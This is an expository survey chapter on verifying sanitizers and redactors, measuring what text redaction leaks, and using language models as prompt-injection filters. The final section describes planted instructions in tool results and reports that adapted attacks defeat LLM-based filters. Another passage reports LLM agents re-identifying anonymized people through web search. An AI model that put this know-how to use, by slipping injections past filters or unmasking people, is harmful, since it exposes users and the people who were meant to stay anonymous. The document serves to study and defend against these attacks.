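
### Saner: string analysis backed by tests

*Saner* (Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues, 2008) applied string analysis to PHP web applications, mainly to detect cross-site scripting, an attack in which a visitor's text makes other people's browsers run a script. Its danger automaton for this attack accepts any text containing `<`, the character that opens an HTML tag. Programmers also put harmless tags into pages, so *Saner* leaves their fixed text out of the computed set.

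When Saner can't model an operation exactly, such as building up text in a loop, it treats the result as if it could be any text. This keeps its proofs valid but causes false alarms. For example, the company could also have correctly repaired its redactor by repeating the deletion until the text stopped changing, but an analysis like Saner's would still raise an alarm.

Saner therefore tests each suspected sanitizer. It collects the sanitizing operations on every path from source to sink, runs them on a list of known attacks, and checks whether any attack survives. One attack begins with `<scr<scriptipt`, which becomes `<script` if the sanitizer deletes `<script` only once. The company's redactor reassembled an account number in the same way.

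The five applications that Balzarotti and colleagues examined had 2,188 sinks, and sanitized text reached 139 of them:

| Result | Sinks |
|---|---|
| Simple taint analysis found no problem | 28 |
| String analysis proved the sanitizer correct | 45 |
| A test attack got through | 14 |
| String analysis raised an alarm, but no test attack got through | 52 |

Thirteen of the 14 vulnerabilities were new. Balzarotti and colleagues inspected the other 52 suspects by hand and found them all harmless. All 45 proofs came from one application, MyEasyMarket. String analysis proved no sanitizers correct in the other four applications, so the verdicts on suspected sanitizers there depend on the tests and the manual inspection. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof, because the list of attacks may be incomplete.

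The errors were easy to overlook. MyEasyMarket removed every character outside an approved list, part of which read `.-@`. The programmer meant a dot, a hyphen and an at sign, but a hyphen between two characters in such a list stands for a range, and the range from the dot to the at sign includes `<`, `=` and `>`. Another application, Jetbox, blocked a list of HTML attributes that can run scripts, but the list lacked `onfocus`.

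The 45 proofs also do not cover scripting attacks that need no `<`, which are possible, for instance, when an application lets visitors change the attributes of an existing tag. Balzarotti and colleagues acknowledge this and say that catching these attacks would take a more complex danger automaton.

### BEK: comparing sanitizers as machines

String analysis gives the set of possible outputs but doesn't record which input led to which output. A *transducer*, an automaton that writes text as it reads, does record this.

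Consider two ways of masking numbers. One mask replaces every digit with `#`. The other replaces each run of digits with a single `#`, and it needs two states to remember whether it is inside a number:

| State | Next character | Writes | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside a number | a digit | `#` | inside |
| Outside a number | anything else | the same character | outside |
| Inside a number | a digit | nothing | inside |
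| Inside a number | anything else | the same character | outside |

Both masks can output any text without digits and nothing else, so string analysis can't tell them apart, even though the digit-by-digit mask reveals how long each number is.

Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues (2011), in *Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK*, describe a small programming language, BEK, whose programs a compiler can turn into transducers. A transition in these transducers can carry a condition such as "is a letter or digit", so the machine doesn't need a separate transition for every character in Unicode. Combined with a solver for logical formulas, this lets BEK answer three questions about sanitizers *A* and *B*:

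- **Are they equivalent?** BEK searches for an input on which they differ. For the two masks, `00` is such an input, because one writes `##` and the other `#`.
- **Does their order matter?** BEK builds one machine for *A* followed by *B* and another for *B* followed by *A*, and checks whether the two are equivalent.
- **Does applying *A* twice change the result?** BEK compares *A* followed by *A* with *A* alone.

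The order of steps can decide whether a redactor works. Suppose one step replaces hyphenated account numbers with `[ACCOUNT]` and another removes hyphens. The replacement has to run first. Otherwise the text contains 44710093, which the pattern doesn't match, and the number stays in the output. Hooimeijer and colleagues give a real example from a Google library for web pages. Its two escaping functions, one for JavaScript and one for HTML, stop certain attacks only if the HTML function runs first.

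Applying a sanitizer twice exposes the faulty deletion, because the second pass deletes the account number that the first pass created. This test proves little on its own, though. A standard HTML encoder fails it by turning `&` into `&amp;` and then into `&amp;amp;`, which displays incorrectly but isn't an attack. A function that does no sanitizing and returns its input unchanged would pass.

Hooimeijer and colleagues compared seven versions of a common HTML encoder, three of which they had commissioned from freelance programmers, to see how much supposedly identical sanitizers differ. Four were equivalent, and the other three differed from these and from one another. One left single quotation marks unencoded, which can let an attacker break out of an HTML attribute. Only 28.6% of the pairs gave the same result when applied in either order, and these were exactly the pairs of equivalent encoders,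 for which order can't matter.

BEK can also work backward from a known attack to an input that would produce it. For text placed inside an HTML attribute, six of the seven encoders could produce 6.5% of the attack strings in the test set, while the seventh could produce none.

The equivalence checks took less than a minute, but translating the seven encoders into BEK by hand took about three days. BEK can't express some sanitizers. Four of the 21 filters that Hooimeijer and colleagues took from Internet Explorer 8 must store a list of characters that can grow without limit, which BEK doesn't allow. A redactor that gives each customer a consistent pseudonym has the same problem, because it must remember every name it has seen.

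Hooimeijer and colleagues note that their analyses also suit functions that remove private data. One of their checks tests whether a sanitizer is *reversible*, meaning that its output determines its input. They regard reversibility as an aid to debugging, but a reversible redactor would hide nothing. An irreversible redactor can still leak badly. If it deletes only the last digit of an account number, the supplier has just ten candidates left.

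### Proving that two runs give the same output

Neither kind of analysis, as described so far, establishes the two-run requirement that texts differing only in the secret must lead to the same output. Ordinary program verifiers can't state this requirement directly, because they prove facts about one run at a time. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, solve this by joining two copies of a program, with every variable in the second copy renamed. One run of the combined program then contains two runs of the original. For a program *C*, the statement to prove is

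{public₁ = public₂} *C*₁; *C*₂ {output₁ = output₂}.

The braces on the left hold what the verifier may assume at the start, and those on the right hold what it must prove about the end. For the digit-by-digit mask, the combined program is:

```
out1 = ""
for c in text1:
    out1 += "#" if c.isdigit() else c

out2 = ""
for c in text2:
    out2 += "#" if c.isdigit() else c
```

The proof assumes that the two texts have the same length and that, at each position, either both have the same character or both have a digit. Where both have a digit, both copies add `#`. Everywhere else the characters are the same, so both copies add the same character. The outputs are therefore equal after every position, including the last.

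Without the assumption about length, the proof fails because "Invoice 447" becomes `Invoice ###` and "Invoice 20981" becomes `Invoice #####`. The two-state mask turns both into `Invoice #`, so it would meet the requirement even without that assumption. The assumption on the left determines whether length counts as part of the secret.

This argument compares the copies step by step, but in the combined program the first loop finishes before the second starts. So a verifier needs an exact description of what each loop computes, and often a person has to write it. Researchers have since made this easier by interleaving the copies, or by turning pairs of paths through the program into formulas that a solver can check automatically.

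Self-composition accepts some safe programs that a label-based checker rejects. Suppose a program branches on whether a customer is a VIP, which is secret, but prints "Dear customer" in both branches. A checker with program-counter labels marks the greeting as secret because a secret decided which branch ran. A self-composition proof, which compares two runs of the program, shows that the greeting is always the same.

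Self-composition can also allow a deliberate release of information. Barthe and colleagues use the example of a program that compares a code with a secret PIN and has to reveal whether they match. They also assume that the comparison has the same result in both runs, and then prove that the outputs are equal. The pump company can likewise assume that two complaints have the same category and prove that they lead to the same email.

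*Violet* (2026) presents a logic for proofs of this kind. It expresses the goal as independence, which means that an observer who knows the value the policy releases must learn nothing more about the secret from the public result.

Basic self-composition ignores runs that never finish. If a redactor hangs whenever a customer's name contains an accent, the proof can still succeed, even though the supplier could notice the missing email. Barthe and colleagues also describe a stricter version that accounts for these runs.

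### Checking taint models written by a language model

A method that Kishor and colleagues at Amazon Web Services published in September 2026 checks a different kind of claim, namely which of a function's inputs may reach which of its outputs. A short description called a taint model lists these possible flows, which lets a checker skip the function's code. In their system, a language model writes the taint model and a separate algorithm tries to prove it sound.

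In their main example, a function receives a web request and a log, writes the request to the log, and returns an error message if something goes wrong. The taint model lists one flow, from the request to the log. Every flow that the model leaves out must be impossible:

- from the request to the return value,
- from the log to the return value,
- from the log to the request.

The algorithm tries to rule out each of these flows with analyses that need little computation. A type analysis rules out flows into simple arguments such as strings, because Go, the example's language, passes them as copies and a function can't send data back through them. A pointer analysis checks whether the function writes to the memory behind an argument. If it doesn't, no data can flow into that argument. The pointer analysis also rules out flows into a return value that is always a constant. A read analysis rules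 out flows from any input that the function never reads.

In the example, the return value is either empty or a fixed error message, which rules out the two flows into it. The flow from the log to the request remains because the pointer analysis is too imprecise to exclude it. The algorithm then analyzes the function's own code to derive the conditions that the functions it calls must meet. It makes these conditions as loose as possible, so that there is less to prove, and checks each one in the same way.

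Kishor and colleagues tested 97 taint models from six Go codebases. Some models describe an operation with many implementations, so the 97 models cover 2,535 functions. The algorithm proved the models sound for 93% of these functions. The unproved flows were all in the largest codebase, where the language model had stopped without repairing some of its taint models. With the checked models, taint analysis finished on three codebases where it had previously exceeded a 30-minute limit. Checking and analysis together took less than four minutes on each, and the models caused no additional false alarms.

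The 93% figure overstates how much the algorithm proved. For more than 2,000 of the functions, the language model had written the most general taint model, which allows every input to reach every output. Such a model rules out no flows, so it is sound by definition and needs no proof.

For `redact`, the most general model would be sound but useless: because it allows that the complaint may reach the output, the checker would keep the "secret" label. To justify clearing the label, the model would have to leave out the flow from the complaint to the output. But a working redactor copies most of the complaint's words, so the algorithm would reject this model. The model can't express that the customer's name is gone while the description of the fault remains.

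The method suits structured data better, because a taint model can treat the fields of some objects separately. If a function reads a record's `fault` field but not its `name` field, the algorithm could prove that the name doesn't reach the output. It could also detect a redactor that copies the raw complaint to a log, if the taint model leaves out that flow.

The method can also accept a redactor that leaks, because it ignores implicit flows. Consider this one:

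```
def redact(text):
    if "Keller" in text:
        return "Report A"
    return "Report B"
```

Both return values are constants. If the company wrote this function in Go, the algorithm would find no data flow from the text to the result, although the result reveals whether the complaint mentions Keller. A function with ten such branches, returning "0" to "9", could copy an account number one digit at a time. Kishor and colleagues state that their method does not cover such implicit flows. Self-composition would reject the function, because complaints from Maria Keller and Ahmed Said produce different reports. *Symmaries* (2025), which infers security summaries for Java programs, is also designed to meet this stronger standard and includes a proof of noninterference.

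### Hand-written sanitizers on 20,000 websites

In *Hand Sanitizers in the Wild*, Klein, Barber and colleagues (2022) used string analysis to find out how often programmers get sanitizers wrong. They visited the 20,000 most popular websites with a version of Firefox modified to record every operation on text that came from a web address and reached a place where the browser might run it as code. They reconstructed the sanitizers from these recordings, computed their possible outputs, and compared the outputs with attacks designed for the exact place where the text was used.

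Klein and colleagues found 817 different sanitizers and could analyze 705. Of these, 88 (12.5%) were insecure where the websites used them. They could still test 78 of the 88 on the live sites, and for 40 (51.3%) they ran code in the browser. For 20 of the other 38, further string operations had removed the attack. The 12.5% therefore includes sanitizers that are insecure on their own but are used alongside other code that blocks the attack.

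The other 617 sanitizers were not proved secure. The recordings contain only operations that ran, so a sanitizer may do something else on a branch that none of the visits triggered. The analysis also covered only the attacks that Klein and colleagues had generated.

Several faults found in sanitizers would be just as serious in a redactor. One sanitizer deleted the word `alert`, so `alalertert` came out as `alert`. Others used JavaScript's `replace` function with a plain string, which changes only the first occurrence. A redactor with the line `text.replace("Maria Keller", "[NAME]")` would mask the customer's name once and leave every later mention.

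Among websites that hosted their own sanitizer, 9.9% had an insecure one, compared with 4.7% of those that loaded one from another domain.

Many sanitizers were also secure only in the context they were written for. OWASP, a web security organization, lists the characters to encode in each context. Among sanitizers for ordinary HTML text, 46% covered the whole list, compared with 18% for HTML attributes and 7% for JavaScript. A sanitizer that encodes only double quotation marks is safe inside a double-quoted attribute, but not if someone changes the attribute to single quotation marks. A proof of its correctness would then no longer apply, even though the sanitizer's code is the same.

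### Specifying what is dangerous or secret

Every proof in this section compares code with a specification, such as a danger automaton or an assumption about which inputs differ only in the secret. The specification is comparatively easy to write for database attacks, because SQL's formal grammar determines which characters can change a command's meaning. A specification for account numbers is manageable too, although the pattern in the company's redactor doesn't cover "4471 0093" or a number spelled out in words.

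Names are harder. The company could build a danger automaton from its customer list and prove that no listed name can appear in an email. But if one customer is called May, the automaton would forbid any email saying that a pump arrived in May. It would still allow the misspelling "Maria Kellar", which the supplier would easily recognize, and the earlier sentence about running the only bakery in the village. No automaton can accept exactly the texts that identify somebody, because whether a text identifies somebody depends on what the reader already knows.

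Self-composition requires the company to say which complaints differ only in the secret. This is simple on a form with a separate field for the name, but in prose the name affects other words. The summary "Maria Keller says her pump leaks" would need "his" if the customer were Ahmed Said. If the company counts the pronoun as part of the secret, the redactor has to change it too. If it doesn't, the proof can succeed with "her" left in the email, and the supplier learns that the customer is a woman.

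## How much private information redaction leaves behind

Nobody can specify exactly which texts identify a person, so a company that redacts prose has to measure what its redactor misses. The most important measurement is recall, the share of the personal data that the redactor finds, because any data it misses stays in the text.

### Patterns, recognizers and language models

A *pattern* describes a fixed format, such as the two groups of four digits in an account number. It can also depend on the surrounding words. In the designs that *Redacting Personal Data* compares, one pattern replaces a date only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", so the years of a person's past jobs stay in the text. Patterns miss anything in an unexpected format, and they can't find names, which have no fixed format. A pattern for any two capitalized words would match "Maria Keller", but also job titles and company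 names.

A redactor can still search for a name it already has. If the complaint comes from Maria Keller's customer account, it can search for "Maria Keller", "Maria" and "Keller". This *known-entity rule* doesn't find the names of other people in the text, such as a technician she mentions.

A *trained recognizer*, a statistical model trained on texts in which people marked the names, can find unknown names. It uses a word and its context to classify the word as part of the name of a person, place or organization, or as none of these. It tends to miss names written differently from those in its training texts, and it does not detect anything outside its categories. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft, combines a recognizer with pattern matching.

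*Redacting Personal Data* tested four designs on 100 synthetic résumés with 900 personal details to remove and 600 business terms to keep. All four used the known-entity rule. The hybrid uses Presidio only for names and patterns for everything else. The fast hybrid does the same but runs Presidio's recognizer directly.

| Design | Details removed | Business terms kept | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
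| Patterns | 88.9% | 100% | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 100% | 37.59 ms |
| Hybrid | 100% | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| Fast hybrid | 100% | 100% | 13.48 ms |

The patterns missed 100 details, the reference's name on each résumé. Speed doesn't justify these misses, because the language-model call that follows took about nine seconds. The recognizers' perfect scores are weaker evidence for other texts, because the résumés averaged 523 characters, shared one layout and repeated the same five reference names. The business terms survived partly because the testers had added a list of exceptions. Without it, the recognizer would have taken the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person.

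A *language model* can follow a written policy, so it can remove information that has neither a format nor a category, such as any mention of a planned lawsuit. But the policy may omit cases that its writer didn't foresee. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) describes a redactor that hides a suspect's race from the prosecutors who decide on charges. With its first instructions, the redactor leaked information about race in 30.0% of cases. Among other things, it didn't consistently recognize police abbreviations such as "W/F", which give race and gender together. Naming these abbreviations in the instructions improved the results substantially, but the developers measured the improvement on the same cases they had learned from.

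### Recall on unfamiliar text

Recall can fall sharply when a recognizer meets text from a new place. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, trained a recognizer on 4,470 notes from a Belgian hospital. They measured recall as the share of identifying characters that it detected:

| Recognizer | 300 notes from the same hospital | 100 notes from a general practice |
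|---|---|---|
| Trained on the hospital's notes | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| Trained only on synthetic notes | 96.1% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small language model | 84.2% | 60.8% |

They also altered the notes to see what caused the misses. Replacing the names with others made no significant difference, but changing the format of patients' names in synthetic notes lowered the hospital-trained recognizer's performance by 19.2 percentage points. The pump company could see a similar drop if it tested its redactor on emails and then used it on scanned forms where the customer's name appears as "KELLER, M."

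Older tools are generally weak at detecting shortened names. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 51 types of personal data in 25 languages, tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records. Presidio found 23% of details given in full but only 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. Two language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 78% and 84% of the partial ones. In the most sensitive categories, which include health and religion, Presidio found 7% of details and the language models found 74% and 77%. Presidio missed nearly all details of many types in this broad collection, so a company that needs to detect only English names and phone numbers should expect better results from it.

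A redactor can both miss names and remove too much. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined tutoring messages that a data provider had already redacted. It found 201 messages that still contained personal data, mostly names. Yet over 99% of what the provider had removed as driver's license numbers was not personal data. A pump complaint also contains harmless numbers that the supplier needs, such as part numbers and pressure readings.

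### RedacBench: removing what a policy forbids

Recall counts listed items, but a policy may forbid a piece of information however it is worded. To measure whether redaction removes such information, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026), in *RedacBench*, collected 514 texts (student essays, emails from the energy company Enron, and emails from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state) and wrote 187 security policies. They then broke the texts into 8,053 *propositions*, small statements that a reader can infer. For example, if a writer mentions attending a meeting at a company, one proposition might be that she works there.

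After redaction, a language model judges which propositions a reader could still infer. Two scores follow:

- **Security** is the share of forbidden propositions that are gone.
- **Utility** is the share of permitted propositions that remain.

Jeon and colleagues compared masking, which deletes words and phrases that match the policy, with rewriting, in which a model rephrases the whole text to comply. They also fed the rewritten text back for a second pass. Each cell gives security and then utility, in percent, for three of the eleven models:

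| Method | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 41.8 / 75.8 | 44.6 / 78.3 | 51.6 / 72.8 |
| One rewrite | 63.4 / 57.2 | 59.5 / 68.6 | 63.5 / 59.1 |
| Two rewrites | 80.9 / 37.6 | 68.5 / 55.8 | 75.8 / 44.4 |

With every model, masking left about half or more of the forbidden information in place, because the rest of the text still implied it. The highest security score in the study was 80.9%. At that score, about a fifth of the forbidden information remained, and nearly two thirds of the permitted information was lost.

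These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Jeon and colleagues also chose texts whose sensitive content depends on context, which makes the task harder than average. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, wrongly rejected 1.45% of the propositions that the original texts supported and wrongly accepted 2.62% of those whose evidence had been removed. These errors are too small to explain the trade-off, but a stronger reader than this small model might infer more from the redacted texts.

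An agent may have to redact a conversation as it arrives, before later messages are available. When Jeon and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 nano the texts piece by piece, its security score fell from 64.1% to 55.2%, because some details became sensitive only once a later passage appeared.

### RedactionBench: what people agree is private

In *REDACTIONBENCH*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) labeled the personal data in 200 documents by hand. *Mandatory* items, such as passwords, need redaction everywhere. Whether *contextual* items need it depends on who will read the document and why. When 85 volunteers redacted parts of these documents, they removed 89.4% of the mandatory items and left 94.1% of the harmless text alone, but removed only 47.7% of the contextual items. Some volunteers removed nearly all of the contextual items and others hardly any.

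The benchmark's *R-Score* therefore doesn't require a redactor to remove contextual items:

R-Score = covered mandatory items / (all mandatory items + penalties).

Covering half of an item counts as covering 0.5 items. Each stretch of harmless text that the redactor masks adds a penalty of 1, or 2 if it fills the whole gap between two items. Masking only part of a contextual item also adds a penalty. Suppose a document has four mandatory items, and a redactor covers three completely and half of the fourth, and masks one harmless word in a longer passage. The redactor's score is 3.5 / (4 + 1) = 0.70.

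Large language models that used file-editing tools averaged 0.71. The best of the small recognizers, a group that includes OpenAI's Privacy Filter, reached 0.58, and the best small language model reached 0.45. On the 48 documents from the user study, the large models scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for the volunteers' majority vote.

If a document has at least one mandatory item, a redactor can usually get a perfect score while leaving every contextual item in place. The score is suitable for comparing tools, since people disagree about contextual items. But the pump company can't use it to determine whether the supplier will recognize a customer from those items.

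### Redakto's favorable results

In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) report much better figures for a redaction tool that an organization can run on its own computers. They trained recognizers on German texts and measured F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of detected items that are correct). The best recognizers reached about 0.94 on emails and 0.95 on legal documents. Scores were lower on clinical texts, which had only 1,439 marked items.

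They also tested whether redaction makes texts less useful. In one test, classifiers were used to classify judgments of the European Court of Human Rights by whether a state had violated the human rights convention. The best classifier scored 0.86 on the original texts and between 0.84 and 0.86 on redacted ones, depending on the style of the placeholders.

RedacBench found a steep trade-off and Redakto almost none, but they measured different things. A classifier can recognize a violation without knowing the applicant's name, so removing names has little effect on its performance. RedacBench counts every lost statement and also requires the removal of facts that have no name attached. Saha and colleagues also ran the usefulness tests on English texts with a different recognizer, so the F1 and usefulness scores describe different redactors. They did not test whether a reader could identify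 the people in the redacted texts.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a redactor finds each mention of personal data with probability *r*, and its errors are independent. The probability that it finds all *n* mentions in a text is then *r*ⁿ. For 99% recall and 50 mentions, this is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, so about 40% of such texts still contain personal data after redaction.

| Recall per mention | 5 mentions | 10 mentions | 50 mentions |
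|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.1% |

*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) gives a recall of about 95% as the practical benchmark for clinical notes, and the general-practice notes of Hellemans and colleagues contained about 40 identifiers each. A redactor with independent errors would need a recall of 99.98% to completely redact 99% of texts with 50 identifiers each.

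Real errors aren't independent. A recognizer that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it throughout the text, so the misses are concentrated in fewer texts. The formula still gives the right order of magnitude in many cases, and some limits hold however the errors cluster. With 99% recall and 50 mentions per text, the redactor misses half a mention per text on average, so at most half of the texts can leak. At least 1% must leak, and the share is exactly 1% if the redactor finds either every mention in a text or none.

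Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, measured leaks per document in 1,000 synthetic contracts, letters and medical summaries in British English and 1,000 in Russian, with about 26 and 30 personal details per document respectively. The best existing tools left at least one complete detail visible in 58% of the English documents and 61% of the Russian ones. If errors were independent, even a tool that caught about 97% of personal details would produce the English figure.

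Beskorovainyi's tool, which combines two of the existing ones, leaked in 0.2% and 0.3% of the documents. He published the test set and the rules for judging it before the final run. But the documents came from the same generator he had used to develop the tool over six earlier rounds, and he tested no real documents.

Scanned pages are harder, because the redactor also has to read the image and find the right place to mask. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested systems on 500 images of business documents in which the personal data had been marked. Even the best system, GPT-5.5 with a tool for cropping and enlarging the image, missed at least one name, contact detail or reference number on 96.8% of the pages that contained any. This figure somewhat overstates the leaks, because a detection counted only if its box closely matched the marked area and it named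 the right type of data, and a box with the wrong type would still hide the text.

### Identifying people without identifiers

These error rates concern items on a list. Even a redactor with perfect recall leaves the rest of the text, which an agent with a search engine can use to identify the person. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested how well this works on 822 people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to public pages about their work. A language model used facts from those pages to write an invented interview with each person, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. They knew whom each interview was based on, so they could check every answer the agent gave.

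They then asked language models to identify the interviewees, allowing up to ten web searches per interview and blocking results from the Reddit forum. The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews. Without any search, three models still identified 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training. Searching helped because it brought up the right name, and once the name appeared in a search result, the models identified the person in 91.2% of cases.

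The attackers often suggested wrong names, but for several of them, the names rated as highly likely were usually correct. In the six best-calibrated configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those the model rated as highly likely.

To test defenses, Wen and Li selected 143 interviews that at least one of twelve attackers had solved, and applied each defense to all of them:

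| Defense | Characters changed | Average identification rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.1% |
| Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that resemble those used in earlier attacks | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing personal facts with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Instructing the attacking model to respect privacy | 0 | 21.6% |

After Presidio redacted the interviews, at least one attacker still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Presidio looks for names, places and similar items, but the attackers could identify people from ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's role combined with a project and a time period.

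False facts worked better, though some models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and kept their original guess. The pump company couldn't use this defense, since a supplier needs true facts about the pump. The privacy instruction had the largest effect on the final answers, but it works only if whoever runs the model wants the name withheld. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name as instructed, its searches had already retrieved it.

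Everyone in this study had a public profile, so the rates don't apply to the average customer. Among 1,250 real, anonymized interviews that the AI company Anthropic published, Wen and Li could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%.

### Rewriting text against agents that search the web

The same published interviews served as test material for a stronger defense. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, selected 53 in which an agent had found the interviewee, or a small group such as the authors of a paper, with evidence that people could check. Their system, AURA, rewrites such a text in three stages:

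1. A language model with web search lists the attributes that could identify this particular person, in addition to eight standard ones such as age and occupation.
2. A model repeatedly guesses these attributes from the text and rewrites the text to prevent the guess. Comparing the result with the original shows which passages are risky.
3. A model writes several replacements for those passages only. AURA chooses among them by how much they still reveal, and then by how much useful content they keep.

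Three attacking models with web search then tried to identify the people again. To measure content, the researchers checked how many links between an interviewee's background and his or her statements a reader could still recover. The table gives the range over the three attackers, and for AURA also over three versions built on different language models:

| Method | People identified, of 53 | Content recovered |
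|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite, detailed instruction | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| An earlier method of repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

The detailed instruction, which specified what to preserve as well as what to change, left about twice as many people identifiable as the short instruction did. Random word replacement has a mathematical privacy guarantee, but at its strongest setting it destroyed all the measured content.

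AURA's advantage came mainly from searching for attributes specific to each person. When it protected only the eight standard attributes, attackers identified 3 to 14 people. AURA has no formal guarantee, though, and the test used only 53 texts. Even if an attacker identifies nobody in 53 texts, the true identification rate could be as high as about 5.5%, at 95% confidence. A later attacker with a better model or new web pages could also identify people these three attackers could not.

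### Traces of the removal itself

A model can also reveal removed information by describing the removal. Suppose an employee asks a model to draft the email to the supplier, then asks it to leave out the customer's threat to sue. The model deletes the sentence and adds: "I have removed the reference to legal action." If the employee forwards the whole reply, the supplier learns of the threat. The redactor wouldn't stop this, because the added sentence contains no name or number.

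Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, call such statements *revision traces*. In public collections of chatbot conversations, they found 26,753 requests to revise something, and 8.8% of the replies contained a trace. In the largest collection, the rate was 36.8% when the user had asked the model to remove something.

To measure how much these traces reveal, researchers built 100 tasks in which a user asks for an item in a text and later withdraws it. Across six models, about half of the replies mentioned the change. An automated reader that saw only the reply could work out the withdrawn item in about 13% of cases. The traces caused most of these recoveries. Among 1,239 replies with a trace, the reader recovered the item from 303. That number fell to 24 when the researchers deleted the sentence with the trace, but only to 293 when they instead deleted an unrelated sentence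 of similar length.

The earlier request also affected recovery. When the user had never asked for the item and only said at the end to leave it out, recovery was 5.9%, compared with 14.7% in the matching tasks where the user had asked for it and then withdrawn the request.

Most traces appeared in remarks before or after the text itself, so the simplest defense is to send only the text. This reduced recovery from 13.7% to 0.6% in ordinary conversations, and from 13.4% to 2.9% for agents working with files. Telling the model that the recipient would see its whole reply was less effective, leaving a trace in 36.4% of replies. A filter that deleted sentences about the edit lowered recovery to 1.3% in conversations and 3.1% for agents, but a company using it would have to keep a record of the withdrawn item and its other names.

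### Two different claims about a redacted text

The rule that lets `redact` clear "secret" can rest on the claim that the email contains no listed identifier, or on the stronger claim that the email doesn't identify the customer. The interviews in *AGENTDOXX* contained no listed identifiers, apart from occasional oversights, but the best attackers still named almost half of the people.

The law often requires that people not be identifiable from redacted data. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues cite a recital of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation under which identifiability depends on all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, including links to other information. Those means now include an inexpensive AI agent with a search engine.

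The pump company can keep the claims apart by splitting "secret" into two kinds of taint, "listed identifier" and "identifying". The complaint carries both, and the transfer rule for redaction subtracts only "listed identifier":

| Value | Label |
|---|---|
| `complaint` | listed identifier, identifying, untrusted |
| `summary` | listed identifier, identifying, untrusted |
| `clean` | identifying, untrusted |

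Even this rule needs evidence. If the list contains only the values in Maria Keller's customer record, the program can search each email for those exact values before sending it and stop the email if it finds one. But if the list includes every name a complaint might mention, the company's only evidence is the redactor's measured recall, and the checker will clear the label on every email, including those in which the redactor missed a name.

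No such search exists for the "identifying" taint, because whether a summary identifies a customer depends on what the supplier knows and can look up. If the policy for `send_email` forbids that taint, a free-text summary fails the check however good the redactor is. The company can then either send one of its four prewritten reports or record a decision to let the supplier see summaries from which it may recognize some customers.

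## Language models as injection filters and release checkers

Some designs use a language model to judge whether a text is safe, because no exact search can find everything in an email that might identify a customer, or everything in a complaint that might mislead an agent. The model can be an injection filter, which removes hostile instructions from a text before the agent reads it, or a release checker, which decides whether a text derived from private records may go out. The model acts as a sanitizer if the taint checker clears the "untrusted" label after the filter or the "secret" label after the release check.

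### A filter between the tools and the agent

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a filter that they compare to a network firewall and call the Sanitizer. It is a second language model, and it handles every tool result in the same way:

1. The tool returns its result, which may contain planted text.
2. The Sanitizer receives the result along with the user's task and the arguments of the tool call.
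3. It writes the result out again without anything it takes for an injection, and explains what it removed.
4. The agent receives only the rewritten version.

The filter needs no retraining, and its instructions were the same for every model and benchmark. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent's model, it did better than CaMeL, whose figures come from its own developers:

| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
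|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53.6% | 54.5% |

The Sanitizer caught 99.53% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. The agent apparently ignored the few injections that got through. Nine tasks failed more often with the Sanitizer than without it. The Sanitizer had removed something the agent needed in two of them, and the agent made a mistake of its own in the other seven.

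Bhagwatkar and colleagues warn that these benchmarks are too easy. Most of the attacks follow a fixed format, often with conspicuous tags, so even a weak filter can recognize them. Some AgentDojo attacks also distorted the scores by overwriting data the task required, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent failed whether or not it obeyed the attacker. Agent Security Bench forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection. When the researchers let an undefended agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from about 74% to 9%.

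### Tests with attackers who adapt

The same researchers then attacked the Sanitizer with injections adapted to it, using AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Attack success rose from 0% to 30.0%. PromptArmor, another filter based on a language model, had a published attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo, but the adapted attacks raised it to 75.5% on the Slack tasks.

Later tests of other filters found the same weakness. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, compared AgentDojo's fixed attack with attacks that a program improved by observing which attempts succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the success rates were:

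| Filter | Fixed attack | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
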